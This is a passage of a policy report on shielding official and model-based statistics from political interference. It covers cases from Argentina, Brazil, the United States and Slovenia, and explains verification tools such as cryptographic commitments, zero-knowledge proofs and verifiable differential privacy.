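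The postponement also damaged trust in the old index. Argentine shares fell by several percent that week. January's inflation was then higher than most private forecasts, which the political consultant Sergio Berensztein told Debre was fortunate, because nobody would have believed 1.2% or 2%. After a postponement like this, people may not believe a low figure even if it is accurate.

The episode was much milder than the manipulation that began in 2007. The government replaced Lavagna with Pedro Lines, INDEC's technical director since 2018, and nobody has shown that the government altered a price. INDEC's figures on travel in and out of Argentina were another source of friction. The Herald reports that they showed money leaving the country and had caused arguments within the government, and that the tourism secretariat had stopped paying for them.

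By late November 2026 INDEC had still not switched. In May the IMF had suggested more independence for INDEC and early publication of inflation data with updated weights, although one of its officials said the new index was not a condition for approving the loan review, according to El Cronista. El Ancasti's *Trabajadores del INDEC cuestionan al Gobierno por frenar el nuevo cálculo* reports that INDEC's workers complained in August that the update had been on hold for 184 days. The presidential spokesman conceded in September that some methods needed updating, but said a change so close to an election year could attract criticism. NoticiasNet's *Tras las críticas de Milei al INDEC, el Gobierno descartó cambios* (2026) adds that no official plan for a change existed.

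On 24 November the new cabinet chief, Diego Santilli, told the Senate that the existing index was "robust" and met international standards. A senator had also asked for INDEC's internal documents, and Santilli replied that its technical reports and memos were not public, according to Diario Jornada's *Santilli defendió la metodología del INdEC para medir la inflación* (2026).

A rule for changing methods could have prevented much of this. The office would review its weights or model on fixed dates, and its head would decide on any change and announce the change and its date months ahead. After that, only a technical fault described in writing could delay the change. A minister could still object, but the objection would go into the public log.

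### Existing rules for models

Several bodies have written quality rules for models in official statistics. The Quality Framework for Statistical Algorithms comes from a group under UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe. It recommends that statistical offices judge an algorithm by its accuracy, explainability, reproducibility, timeliness and cost-effectiveness. At a minimum, reproducibility means that anyone who runs the same code on the same data gets the same result.

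Statistics Canada's Framework for Responsible Machine Learning Processes has four themes: respect for people, respect for data, sound methods and sound application. Project teams assess their own work against a checklist, and colleagues then review it. Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation wrote its *Guidance for Models* after a public outcry in 2020 over an algorithm that graded pupils whose exams the government had cancelled. It asks producers to consider whether they need a model, to test it, to explain its limits and to make someone accountable for it.

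These rules mainly help an office that is free to do good work. *The Future of National Statistical Organisations* (Rahman, 2025) describes quality and ethics frameworks as support for self-assessment and peer review. Neither does much good if a minister can overrule the reviewers. The British guidance comes closest to dealing with political interference, because it builds on a code of practice that leaves decisions about methods to the chief statistician.

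An office that published version D in the invented example could meet most of these requirements. The model is accurate by the usual test, anyone can rerun it, and the office can explain how it works. To guard against pressure, the office also needs rules that require it to fix the method before seeing the results and to keep every version it rejects.

### Proving that the office followed its method

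Outsiders may not believe an office that only says it followed its specification. The office can offer several kinds of proof. The cheapest is to publish its code and data, which takes little beyond staff time, but the office can often publish only part of this material. Survey answers are confidential, and a satellite company may not let the office share the company's building map.

An independent rerun takes more work and might occupy a small team for a few weeks. The office gives a university or another country's statistical office secure access to the confidential files, and the outsiders run the frozen code. The specification should state how closely the results must agree, because different computers can round numbers differently. Gonzalez-Rozada's work shows that outsiders can do a lot even without such access. He could not include products whose prices INDEC doesn't publish, but these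 account for less than 0.1% of household spending.

If the office can't show its files to anyone yet, it can use a cryptographic commitment. It combines the model file with a long random number and publishes a hash of the two:

**commitment = hash(model + random number)**

The hash reveals nothing useful about the model, and the random number stops people from testing guesses against it. When the office releases the model and the random number, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the model is the one the office committed to. An ordinary computer can do this for a file of several gigabytes in under a minute.

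The office could commit to 20 models, wait for the results and open only the commitment to the model with the most convenient result. To prevent this, it should enter every commitment in a numbered public register and open all of them by a set date.

A Merkle tree lets an office commit to many records at once and later reveal just one. The software hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash remains. A million records take about 20 rounds, so an auditor needs only about 20 hashes to check that a given record belongs to the committed file.

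### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the office show that it performed a calculation correctly on data that nobody else can see. In many such systems, software converts the calculation into equations, one for each addition or multiplication, and combines them into two polynomials. The polynomials are identical if and only if every equation holds.

The checker only has to compare the two polynomials at one random point, because two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If it picks that point from 10¹⁸ possible values, the chance of missing an error is at most one in a trillion. Random masking keeps the checker from learning the data.

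The office can use this to prove that a committed model produced the published estimates, or that the specified training on the committed data produced the model. Proving the training takes much more computing time. Kaizen, a system that Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented in 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a neural network with ten million weights, using 16 images per step. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second. Proving times fall quickly as the methods improve, so an office should get a new estimate before it rules out these proofs.

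Most small-area models are far simpler. Applying a formula with 20 covariates to a million grid squares takes 20 million multiplications, and a single large server can probably prove that they were done correctly. For such a model, an independent rerun is still easier than a proof, and more people will understand it.

Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful where data can't leave their owner. A phone company that gives the office only district totals could commit to its records each day and prove that it ran the office's code on those records to calculate the totals.

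### Noise that could hide a bias

Some offices add random noise to published counts so that nobody can work out facts about any one household. Differential privacy is a mathematical way to set how much noise is needed. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census.

An official can hide a bias in the noise. Suppose an office adds noise with a standard deviation of 14 households to the number of poor households in each of 200 districts. An official who secretly subtracts 20 from every count removes 4,000 poor households from the total. The noise alone would mostly cancel out across districts, typically changing the total by only about 200. But outsiders never see the true counts, and a shift of 20 in one district looks like ordinary noise.

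Verifiable differential privacy addresses this problem. Ari Biswas and Graham Cormode described such a method for counts in 2023. A simplified version works like this for one district:

1. The office commits to the true count and to 800 secret bits, each 0 or 1.
2. An outsider then publishes 800 random bits.
3. Each pair of bits acts as a coin toss, which is heads if the two bits differ.
4. The office adds the number of heads, minus 400, to the true count and publishes the result.
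5. It proves in zero knowledge that it followed these steps.

The noise has a standard deviation of √800 ÷ 2 ≈ 14 households. The office can't control the noise because it chose its bits before seeing the outsider's. It keeps its bits secret, so the outsider can't subtract the noise to recover the true count.

The official could still lower the count before the office commits to it. This kind of proof cannot show that the data are true or that the office asked the right question. If a field team replaces poor households with richer ones, the proof will confirm that the office applied its formula correctly to the wrong households. A proof for Argentina's index in January 2026 could have confirmed that INDEC calculated 2.9% exactly as its method required, but that method used spending shares from 2004–05.

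## Publish on a set date, with uncertainty and revisions

Argentina's statistics agency, INDEC, had announced a release date for its new price index, so everyone could see when the government cancelled the release eight days beforehand. A delay is much harder to notice when the public doesn't know that a figure is due. Papua New Guinea's first satellite-based population estimate was never published, and the public learned of it only through a leak.

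### Rules for the release

Under the European Statistics Code of Practice, statistical offices announce the date and time of their releases in advance, explain any departure from the calendar, and give all users the figures at the same moment. An office that follows these rules does not need a minister's approval to publish. South Sudan's population estimate, by contrast, was delayed for almost two years after the fieldwork while two groups of ministers considered it.

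An office that uses models has new excuses for delay, since it can claim that the images arrived late or the software needs another run. The calendar should therefore require the office to publish, on the announced day, either the figure or a signed note that explains what is missing and sets a new date. The office should also list each figure in the calendar before anyone knows the result, so that nobody can quietly drop an unwelcome one.

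Statisticians should write the release themselves, and ministers should comment separately and later. Much of the text can be ready before the result. For example, the office could commit to this sentence: "The estimated poverty rate was __%, which is higher than / lower than / not clearly different from last year's." A fixed rule then selects the wording. Suppose the rate is 36.0% this year and was 37.5% last year, each with a 95% margin of error of 2.5 points from separate samples. The margin for the change is:

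**√(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5 points**

The fall of 1.5 points is smaller than that, so the release has to say the rates are "not clearly different". A minister can still boast of a fall, but journalists can compare that claim with the office's wording.

The release should name the official who approved it and the statisticians who did the work. Readers then know whom to question, and staff can refuse to put their names to a figure they consider wrong.

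### What early access does

Some governments let ministers see figures before the public does. British law allows this up to 24 hours before release for many official statistics. In October 2012 the prime minister, David Cameron, told parliament that "the good news will keep coming" the day before figures showed the economy growing again. He could already have seen those figures. In June 2018 President Trump received the American job figures the evening before their release, and about an hour before they came out he tweeted that he was looking forward to them. Traders correctly took this as a sign of good numbers.

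The best evidence on early access comes from financial markets. Britain's Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers its figures before publication in July 2017. Alexander Kurov, Alessio Sancetta and Marketa Halova Wolfe found, in *Drift Begone!*, that until then prices had tended to move in the right direction shortly before British economic releases. This drift disappeared after the change, so somebody had probably been trading on leaks.

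This evidence is about leaks and doesn't show that ministers used the extra day to change a number. It also may not apply to figures that nobody trades on, such as a district's poverty rate. But a minister who sees an unfavourable modelled estimate a day early can ask the office to run the model again, or schedule a bigger announcement for the same morning. If the law requires early access, the office can limit the damage by publishing a hash of the final tables before showing them to anyone, limiting early access to an hour or two, and naming everyone who saw the tables.

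### Brazil's deforestation figures

In 2019 Brazil's president attacked an official figure derived from satellite images, and the head of the agency that produced it lost his job. The National Institute for Space Research, INPE, has tracked the clearing of the Amazon since 1988, according to Mongabay (2019), an environmental news site. It runs two systems:

- DETER, the fast one, issues daily alerts with the location and area of each new clearing, so that inspectors know where to go.
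- PRODES, the annual survey, uses more detailed images to measure how much forest disappeared between August and the following July.

INPE warned on its website that the alerts "should not be construed as a monthly rate of deforestation", partly because cloud cover varies from month to month. But people added them up by month. Eos (2019), a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, gives the total for June 2019 as 920 square kilometres, 88% more than in June 2018.

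President Jair Bolsonaro told foreign journalists on 19 July that the data were lies. He also suggested that INPE's director, Ricardo Galvão, was working for "some NGO", and complained that nobody had notified him before the monthly figures came out. Galvão defended the data and called the attack cowardly. The science minister removed him on 2 August. Galvão recalls in Scientific American's *Brazil’s Sacked Space Director Speaks Out on Attacks on Science* that the minister was courteous and promised not to restrict INPE's data, but said Galvão's conflict with the president made it impossible for him to stay.

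### What was valid in the government's objections

The day before, environment minister Ricardo Salles had presented two technical criticisms. The ecologist Fearnside (2019) replied to both in *As Amazon deforestation in Brazil rises, Bolsonaro administration attacks the messenger*. Fearnside openly criticized the government, but readers can check most of his argument with simple arithmetic.

Salles pointed out that some of the clearings in the June 2019 alerts had begun months earlier, a few of them before Bolsonaro took office. DETER dates a clearing by when the satellite detects it, which happens only once the clearing has grown to a certain size. But the alerts for June 2018 had the same flaw. If a fifth of the area in each month's alerts had been cleared earlier, the 2019 total would fall from 920 to 736 square kilometres and the 2018 total from about 489 to 391, and the increase would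 still be 88%. Salles spoke only of subtracting from the 2019 total, which in this example would have reduced the increase to about 50%.

He also used sharper commercial images to show that some of the clearings overlapped others INPE had already counted. Fearnside agreed that this would slightly overstate the area, but saw no reason for the overlap to be worse in 2019 than in 2018. He added that a year's alerts almost always add up to less area than the annual survey finds, so on balance DETER undercounts.

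The best objection was INPE's own warning. Clouds can hide clearings in one June and not in the next, so a comparison of two single months is shaky evidence of a trend. The annual survey gave a better answer. These are INPE's figures in square kilometres:

| Year to July | First estimate | Final figure | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7,900 | 7,536 | −4.6% |
| 2019 | 9,762 | 10,129 | +3.8% |
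| 2020 | 11,088 | 10,851 | −2.1% |
| 2021 | 13,235 | 13,038 | −1.5% |

Deforestation in the year that included June 2019 was 34% higher than in the year before. The alerts correctly showed an increase, but taking 88% as the growth for the whole year would have been a large overestimate.

### The late release in 2021

*Lack of transparency and social participation undermine the fight against deforestation* (Coelho-Junior, Valdiones and colleagues, 2022) points out that INPE usually published the first annual estimate before or during the UN climate summit. In 2021 the summit opened in Glasgow on 31 October. INPE's report, which showed a 22% increase, was dated 27 October, but according to Global Issues' *Growing Amazon Deforestation a Grave Threat to Global Climate* (2021), the government did not release it until 18 November, five days after the summit ended. InfoAmazonia (2021) reported that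 it appeared discreetly on INPE's website.

Brazil's delegation had meanwhile brought forward its pledge to end illegal deforestation to 2028, according to SBS's *Deforestation in the Amazon hits 15-year high as illegal logging continues* (2021). The environment minister, Joaquim Leite, denied seeing the data before he went to Glasgow. AP's sources said the government had withheld the figures until the summit was over. AP asked the ministry and the presidency when Leite and Bolsonaro had learned of the figures, but got no reply. The date on the report is strong evidence that INPE had finished it in time, but doesn't show who held it back.

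A public calendar would have made the delay harder to carry out. The government broke a custom, which is easier to explain away than missing a published date and time.

### How far open data limited the damage

Open data made the 2019 figures almost impossible to suppress. Galvão said a newspaper had taken them from a public page that INPE updated daily. General Augusto Heleno, who headed the president's security office, argued that such numbers should be "treated internally" even if they were true, but by then the press had published them. Because the alerts included maps, outsiders could also test Salles's criticisms themselves.

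Open data did not save Galvão's job or guarantee continued openness. Fearnside told Eos that after Galvão's removal, INPE had not put the July figures in the news section of its website, which he took as a change of policy. Galvão thought the attacks had "backfired" by drawing the world's attention to the Amazon, but deforestation kept accelerating for two more years.

The open alerts also could not make up for the late annual survey in 2021. Spring and Paraguassu (2021), of Reuters, reported that the preliminary data had suggested a slight decline. A delegate in Glasgow who relied on that data would have believed that deforestation was falling when it had risen by more than a fifth. To prevent this, INPE would have had to publish the images and classifications behind the annual survey as it worked, or commit to a publication date.

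INPE kept publishing unwelcome annual figures under the government that had removed its director, which suggests that nobody was falsifying them. Galvão also recalled a dispute that was handled better, in 2008, when the governor of Mato Grosso challenged INPE's data and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva flew over the forest by helicopter and confirmed them.

### The Census Bureau's noncitizen-voting report

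In Brazil, politicians attacked a figure that the agency's own scientists had produced. In August 2026, the US Census Bureau published a politically useful figure that its career staff had reportedly not produced. That figure came from record linkage (matching the same people across different files), not an AI estimate. The case is still relevant to modelled statistics because it shows that a statistical office's name can lend credibility to a number.

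On 18 August President Trump posted that the U.S. Census Bureau had proved that more than 24,000 noncitizens voted illegally in 2020, and added "I WON THE ELECTION!" The bureau put its report, *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election, A Beginning Analysis* (2026), online shortly afterwards, according to Democracy Docket's *Trump attempts to use U.S. Census Bureau to revive 2020 election lies*. The report is seven pages long and has no named author.

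A bureau employee, speaking anonymously for fear of retaliation, told NPR that the team that worked on the report did not consist of career civil servants and included people affiliated with the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration (Wang, Joffe-Block and Parks, 2026, *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting*). House Oversight Democrats (2026) wrote to the bureau's acting head that at least six people affiliated with the institute had joined a larger project at the bureau under a political appointee and might have worked on the report. Their letter is partisan and relies on information they have not published.

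The team started with a list of voters from the company Data-Clear and linked it to federal records. It counted voters as noncitizens if they appeared in a source such as green-card or visa records and no other record showed that they had become citizens by election day. It found more than 24,000 noncitizens and over 128 million citizens, and announced that 32 million voter records remained.

Experts raised several objections:

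- Amy O'Hara, who once led the bureau's research on administrative records, told NPR that the team might have confused people with the same name in the same state.
- Richer (2026), in *The Census Bureau’s Unorthodox Foray Into Voter Roll Investigations*, quotes Gabriel Sterling, who helped investigate noncitizen voting in Georgia. Sterling notes that children can become citizens automatically when their parents naturalise, often without any record of it. The team's method could count them as noncitizens unless a passport or some other record cleared them.
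- The report attributes 400 noncitizen voters to Georgia in 2020 alone. A state audit in 2024 had found fewer than a dozen who had ever voted there. Georgia's Republican secretary of state asked the bureau for the identities behind its 400.
- The American Statistical Association (2026) called on the bureau to renounce the work. It pointed out that the bureau's own standards require measures of uncertainty for conclusions drawn from samples, and enough documentation for others to replicate an analysis.

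Some of the report's numbers are also questionable. The 32 million remaining records seem to be the difference between 160 million ballots and the 128 million already examined. But the Data-Clear list contains only 146.7 million voters, so about 13 million of the remaining records would have to come from somewhere else. The team also found only about 63,800 voters who had held green cards and naturalised before the election, although the Pew Research Center estimated that about 23 million naturalised citizens were eligible to vote that year. A narrow definition of the group might explain the difference, but the report does not include an explanation.

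Officials answered few of these criticisms. The bureau, the institute and the White House did not respond to NPR. Nissenbaum asked the White House whether the report supported Trump's claim to have won in 2020, and it sent a link to a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (*Experts skewer new Trump administration analysis claiming noncitizens voted in 2020*, 2026). Lutnick called the report "just the beginning", according to Common Dreams. A White House spokesperson said evidence of noncitizen voting was continuing to "pile up" (WHYY, *Voting by noncitizens is extremely rare*, 2026).

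Even if the count were exact, it would be too small to have changed the election result. In Arizona, for example, it includes 1,100 people, and Trump lost there by 10,457 votes.

### How small an error would be enough

The claimed noncitizens are a tiny share of the records:

**24,000 ÷ 128,000,000 ≈ 0.00019, or about 0.02%**

This is about one record in 5,300. If errors in matching or in the citizenship records made one citizen in 5,300 look like a noncitizen, they would produce the whole figure.

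Such error rates are realistic. In *Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation System*, Layne, Wagner and Rothhaas (2014) tested the bureau's matching system on people whose identity they already knew. They hid the Social Security numbers and counted how often the system picked the wrong person. The main search step picked the wrong person in 0.005% of matches with Medicare data and 0.185% of matches with commercial data.

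At the higher rate, 128 million matches would include about 237,000 wrong ones. If one in ten of these linked a voter to a noncitizen's record, the analysis would wrongly count about 23,700 voters as noncitizens. At the lower rate, there would be only 6,400 wrong matches in total, too few to explain the result.

Nobody outside the team can tell which rate is closer. The team used only "high-confidence" matches, which should reduce errors, but didn't define the term. It cited the paper by Layne and colleagues but gave no error rate of its own. The calculation therefore doesn't prove that the true number is zero, and errors could also have hidden some noncitizen voters. Checking individual cases would settle much of this. Richer, who oversaw Maricopa County's response to a similar exercise in 2021, recalls that a firm using commercial data flagged 34,278 registrations there as problematic.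 The county reviewed them all and agreed that 37 were.

Ordinary release rules would have stopped this report or improved it. They would have required a named official to approve it, the president to wait for the bureau to release it, and the team to explain why it published before it had finished. But the bureau's parent department cut a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, in a revision dated the day after the report, according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*.

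### When retraining changes the past

Unfinished figures can be credible if the office announces how and when it will revise them. In INPE's annual survey, for example, the final figure differed from the first estimate by less than 5% each year between 2018 and 2021, and the revisions went in both directions. On average they lowered the estimate by 1.1%, with a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so there is no sign that the first estimates were biased. Four years are too few for a strong test, but an office that keeps every published version can repeat the test as the record grows.

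Models make revisions more complicated, because retraining can change figures for years that are long past. Suppose the office retrains the invented village model on a 2026 survey, after electrification, and each unit of brightness now lowers the poverty estimate by five points instead of eight. A village ten kilometres from the road brightened from 1 to 2 between 2018 and 2026. Its poverty estimates depend on which weights the office applies to which year:

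| Weights used | 2018 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights for both years | 52% | 44% | −8 points |
| New weights for both years | 55% | 50% | −5 points |
| Each year's own weights | 52% | 50% | −2 points |

All three rows use the same images. A government could claim that poverty fell four times as fast as in the last row by leaving the old model in place. The last row is usually the most credible if both surveys were good, because each year's weights come from that year's interviews. Years without a survey need another rule, such as moving the weights gradually from the old values to the new ones.

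The office should set a revision policy before it retrains its model. The policy can fix the dates on which past figures may change, say once a year and after each new survey, and require the office to revise the whole series rather than selected years. Each release should then show how much each cause contributed to the revision. If an estimate falls from 38% to 35%, for example, the office might attribute two points to new survey data and one to a new building map.

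Serious mistakes can't always wait for the next release date, so the policy should also say how large an error has to be before the office corrects it immediately. The office should keep old versions online with their dates so that people can check later whether the first estimates tended to be too flattering, especially before elections.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials sometimes leave out margins of error because they fear that people will stop believing the figures. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested this in 2020 in experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC's news website. The results suggest that a numerical range around a figure such as unemployment slightly lowers trust in the number and has little effect on trust in its source. A vague warning that the number could be somewhat higher or lower lowered trust more.

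Ana Beatriz Galvão and James Mitchell ran similar experiments with British growth figures. Most participants already knew such figures were uncertain. Showing them an interval or a chart of the likely values made them less likely to take the headline number at face value, but did not reduce their trust in the data.

There is less research on revisions. In the closest study, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner showed Americans different descriptions of COVID-19 projections in 2020. Playing down the uncertainty won more support at first, but learning that the projections had since changed could weaken that support and even reduce trust in science. A statistics office that hides uncertainty may therefore gain some confidence at first but lose it when it next revises its figures.

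None of these experiments tested what happens when a president calls the numbers rigged, as the US president did after the 2025 job revisions. Participants saw a figure once, in a calm setting, and most did not depend on it for aid. The results still favour publishing a numerical range over a vague caution or nothing. The office can also print the date of the next planned revision and the size of past ones next to the range. For its 2021 estimate, INPE could have written: "We will publish the final figure next year. In the last three years it differed from the first estimate by 2% to 5%."

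## Give the statistical office legal protection

A fixed method and a public release calendar help only if the head of the statistical office can refuse to depart from them without being fired. Many governments have promised this protection, either by passing laws or by accepting principles. These rules differ in which figures they cover and what they forbid, but most of all in who can act when a minister ignores them.

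### Four sets of rules

| Rules | Whom they bind | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, endorsed by the General Assembly in 2014 | Nobody in law | No UN body has the power; professional associations protest |
| EU statistics regulation of 2009, amended in 2015 and 2024, with its Code of Practice | Member states, for "European statistics" | The European Commission and the EU's court; peer reviewers for the Code |
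| UK Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 | Government departments and other bodies acting for the Crown | The UK Statistics Authority, which reports to Parliament |
| US evidence law of 2018 and "Trust Regulation" of 2024 | 16 statistical agencies and the departments above them | The White House budget office |

Under the ten UN principles, statistical offices should choose their methods on strictly professional grounds and are entitled to comment when somebody misuses a figure. In 2024 the UN Statistical Commission, where the world's chief statisticians meet, discussed creating a board to review how countries apply the principles. According to Seljak and Nastav's *Independence of official statistics*, the commission quickly dismissed the idea as "international policing".

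The EU regulation is much stronger, because it is law in every member state. Since 2015 it has made the head of each national office solely responsible for the methods, content and timing of European statistics, and forbidden them to take instructions from a government. The reasons for dismissing a head must not compromise professional independence. The 2024 amendment dealt mainly with access to new data sources. The Code of Practice adds detail, but peer reviewers check compliance only every several years and can only make recommendations.

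The EU can also fine a member state for misreporting its debt or deficit. In 2015 it fined Spain €18.9 million because the region of Valencia had understated its health spending. No such fine exists for a false poverty rate or population count.

Britain's 2007 Act put a board, the UK Statistics Authority, between ministers and statisticians. Its regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation, judges figures against a code of practice and can withdraw their official accreditation. It can also criticise a minister in public. But the Act rules out suing a producer for breaking the code.

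The American rules began as a directive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation*. Congress wrote the directive's four duties into the 2018 law. Statistical agencies must be relevant and timely, be accurate, be objective, and protect confidential answers. The Office of Management and Budget's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), known as the Trust Regulation, spells out these duties and took effect on 10 December 2024. Potok's *The Effectiveness of the US Approach to Statistical Agency Professional Autonomy* (2026) explains that agencies must control their own methods and the timing and content of their releases, while the departments above them must keep political influence out.

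The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees all this, is part of the Executive Office of the President. It might intervene if a department secretary pressures an agency, but if the pressure comes from the president, the agency has to complain to the president's own staff.

### The provisions that matter most

**Appointment and dismissal.** A law best protects the head of the statistical office if it sets a fixed term, requires an open competition, and lists the only permitted reasons for dismissal. American law gives the commissioner of labor statistics a four-year term "unless sooner removed", so President Trump could dismiss Erika McEntarfer within hours of a weak jobs report. The director of the Census Bureau has slightly more protection, because the president must send Congress written reasons 60 days before removing the director. A similar rule would not have saved McEntarfer's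 job, but it would have kept her in charge for at least one more monthly report. American courts might not let Congress go much further, since they read the Constitution as giving the president wide power to remove executive officials.

The law should also name an automatic stand-in for the head of the office, such as the most senior career deputy, and set a deadline for filling the post. Otherwise a government can dismiss the head and run the office for years through acting heads, whom it can replace at any time.

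Canada's 2017 reform is a useful model. Only the cabinet can give the chief statistician a directive on methods, and it has to lay the directive before Parliament, so ministers can't overrule the statisticians in secret.

A statistical office also needs control of its computers to have real control of its methods. Wayne Smith resigned as Canada's chief statistician in 2016 because a government-wide agency had taken over his office's computing, which he said gave the agency an effective veto over the office's work. An office that trains models on a ministry's cloud account has the same problem. The ministry can see the results first, or stop an update it doesn't want by claiming that the computing budget has run out.

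Laws that make a statistical office independent rarely protect its budget. Mexico's statistical office, INEGI, has been constitutionally autonomous since 2008, yet it cancelled 14 surveys and other statistical projects in 2019 after legislators cut its budget. A law can require the government to publish the office's own budget request next to the amount it proposes, so that voters can see the difference. It can also list a few surveys, including the audit sample, that the government must fund unless parliament votes separately to cancel them.

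Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal acts, but pressure over a model may not look illegal. An analyst told to publish the lowest of five defensible poverty estimates, for example, would struggle to name a law that the order broke. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive lists the policy areas it covers, and statistics is not among them, though member states can add it. The statistics law should therefore let any analyst file a signed technical objection, forbid the office from punishing them for it, and require the office to keep the objection with the model's records.

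In September 2017 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, repeated the claim that leaving the EU would free up about £350 million a week. David Norgrove, the chair of the Statistics Authority, called this "a clear misuse of official statistics" in an open letter to him. Johnson rejected the criticism, and four months later he said the figure had been too low. The letter could not stop him from making such claims, but it gave journalists a judgement from a nonpartisan body. A public referee like the Authority works best where newspapers report its letters and ministers find them embarrassing.

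### Slovenia's dismissal of its chief statistician

Slovenia had most of these protections in law when it dismissed the head of its statistical office, Bojan Nastav. The EU regulation applied there, and UN data listed its statistics law as complying with the Fundamental Principles every year from 2019 to 2022.

Nastav began a five-year term in August 2019. Janez Janša became prime minister in March 2020, and on 21 May his government dismissed Nastav, effective the next day. Total Slovenia News' *Was the Director of Slovenia's Statistical Office Dismissed for Following the Law?* (2020) cites media reports that he had refused to give confidential information to a group of outside government advisers who had no authority to receive it. Seljak and Nastav write that the government gave no explanation, and that the prime minister later hinted on television that Nastav had been uncooperative. Nastav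 is an interested party, but the European peer reviewers who visited in 2023 also reported that the government gave no explanation.

The European Commission asked Janša to explain the dismissal of the Statistics Office head, according to The Slovenia Times' *PM asked to explain dismissal of Statistics Office head*. In response, he suggested that Commissioner Paolo Gentiloni was playing a political game for the Slovenian left, STA's *Janša hits back at Gentiloni* reports.

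The legal dispute involved two laws. Under the National Statistics Act, the government could dismiss the head only if poor organisation had caused "important disturbances" in the office's work. Under the civil service law, a new government could replace top officials during its first year without giving a reason. Nastav sued, and the first court took two and a half years to reject his case. In October 2023 the Supreme Court held that both laws applied, the statistics law to dismissals for professional failings and the civil service law to political dismissals. By then more than four years of his five-year term would have passed.

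The statistics law therefore restricted the less dangerous kind of dismissal but not the political kind. A sentence in the statistics law stating that it overrides the civil service law could have prevented this. The peer reviewers recommended that Slovenia clarify the point, and Nastav took his case to the Constitutional Court. Seljak and Nastav support changing the law but warn that a future government might ignore the new version too.

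Janša returned to power in 2026. At its first session, his government replaced the heads of the police and the intelligence agency, according to the news site Siol (*Nova vlada je zamenjala šefa policije in Sove*). In July it planned to abolish the council that for 20 years had vetted candidates for top civil service posts, and to let ministers appoint the selection panels instead (*Vlada v ukinitev uradniškega sveta*). In September it replaced the acting head of the state's macroeconomic analysis office (Siol, *Vlada za vršilca dolžnosti direktorja Umarja imenovala Tomaža Peršeta*). By early December there were no reports of a similar change at the statistical office, but under the Supreme Court's reading, every new government has a year to make one.

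### The US Commerce Department drops its ban on interference

The US Commerce Department's scientific integrity policy is a set of internal rules against distorting research. It applies to the whole department, including the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (which calculates GDP) and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (which produces weather and climate data). In a revision dated 19 August 2026, a day after the Census Bureau's noncitizen-voting report, the department removed the parts that dealt directly with political pressure.

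NPR compared the new text with the version of January 2025 and found these changes:

- The old policy banned attempts to interfere in data collection or statistical analysis "without scientific justification". The new one has no such ban.
- The old policy aimed to ensure that findings "are not suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes". That wording is gone.
- The department also removed a reference to independent review of methods, and no longer lists "protection from inappropriate influence" among the hallmarks of scientific integrity.

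The Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026) still prohibits making up data, falsifying results and violating "honesty, objectivity, and transparency". It covers political appointees, contractors and grant recipients, and its definition of scientific work includes modelling and predictive analytics. An appointee who overwrote a model's estimate for one state would clearly break these rules.

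Politically motivated delays and choices of method are harder to punish under the new text. An appointee might order the office to withhold a poverty map until after an election, or to publish the most flattering of five models. Staff could argue that this violates objectivity, but the appointee could call it a difference of opinion, which the policy excludes from research misconduct. Under the old wording, staff could have pointed to an explicit ban on delaying findings for political purposes.

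The complaint procedure is also weak. In agencies without their own procedure, an integrity officer chosen by the commerce secretary decides whether to investigate, selects the five department employees who do so, and makes the final decision. If the secretary names no officer, the deputy secretary or someone the deputy chooses does the job. Complaints against people directly under the secretary or deputy secretary go to the department's inspector general, which is a real safeguard. Beth Jarosz of the Association of Public Data Users told NPR that the new structure still leaves many opportunities to put pressure on staff.

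The Trust Regulation requires statistical agencies to produce data "free from undue influence and the appearance of undue influence". The department's revised policy leaves the requirements of the 2018 law unchanged, so the regulation still applies and political interference at the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis remains illegal. But the revision removed protections that the department has a legal duty to support. Nancy Potok, a former deputy director of the Census Bureau, called it "a major change" and said it needed explaining.

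NOAA is more exposed because it is not one of the 16 agencies that the Trust Regulation covers. NOAA's *Scientific Integrity* (2022) set its own definition of interference, which included suppressing findings or impeding their timely release. Under the revised policy, agencies may have their own rules only if those rules do not conflict with the department's, and the department's integrity officer judges whether they do.

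The department did not answer NPR's questions and has given no public reason for the deletions. In general, it says it is carrying out President Trump's May 2025 order on "Gold Standard Science", which a Department of Commerce web page presents as a way to rebuild public trust. According to NOAA, the order calls for science that is reproducible, transparent, open about error and free of conflicts of interest, among other things. A defender of the revision could say that these standards are more concrete than a ban on "inappropriate influence".

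The standards are good, but they don't replace the ban, because a method chosen for political reasons can still be reproducible. The department also hasn't applied them consistently, since the noncitizen-voting report gave no error rate. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Not So Happy Anniversary* adds that the order has political appointees judge alleged violations.

The revision followed other changes to the department's control over statistics. The Department of Commerce's *Updates* (2026) shows that the department revoked its order on planning statistical surveys in May and issued a new one on protecting confidential data in June. NPR reports that the administration also banned the Census Bureau in June from using a privacy technique it had relied on for decades, which delayed the release of new survey estimates. Whatever the technique's merits, the Trust Regulation leaves the choice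 of method to the agency, and here politicians made it. On 29 November 2026 the department's website still had the August version of the integrity policy.

### Do these laws reach AI-produced figures?

Most statistics laws protect particular institutions, while modelled estimates often come from somewhere else. The table shows which producers the three binding sets of rules cover:

| Producer | EU regulation | UK Act | US Trust Regulation |
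|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical office | Yes, for European statistics | Yes | Yes |
| Space or weather agency | Only if its country has listed it as a producer of European statistics | Yes, if it acts for the Crown | No |
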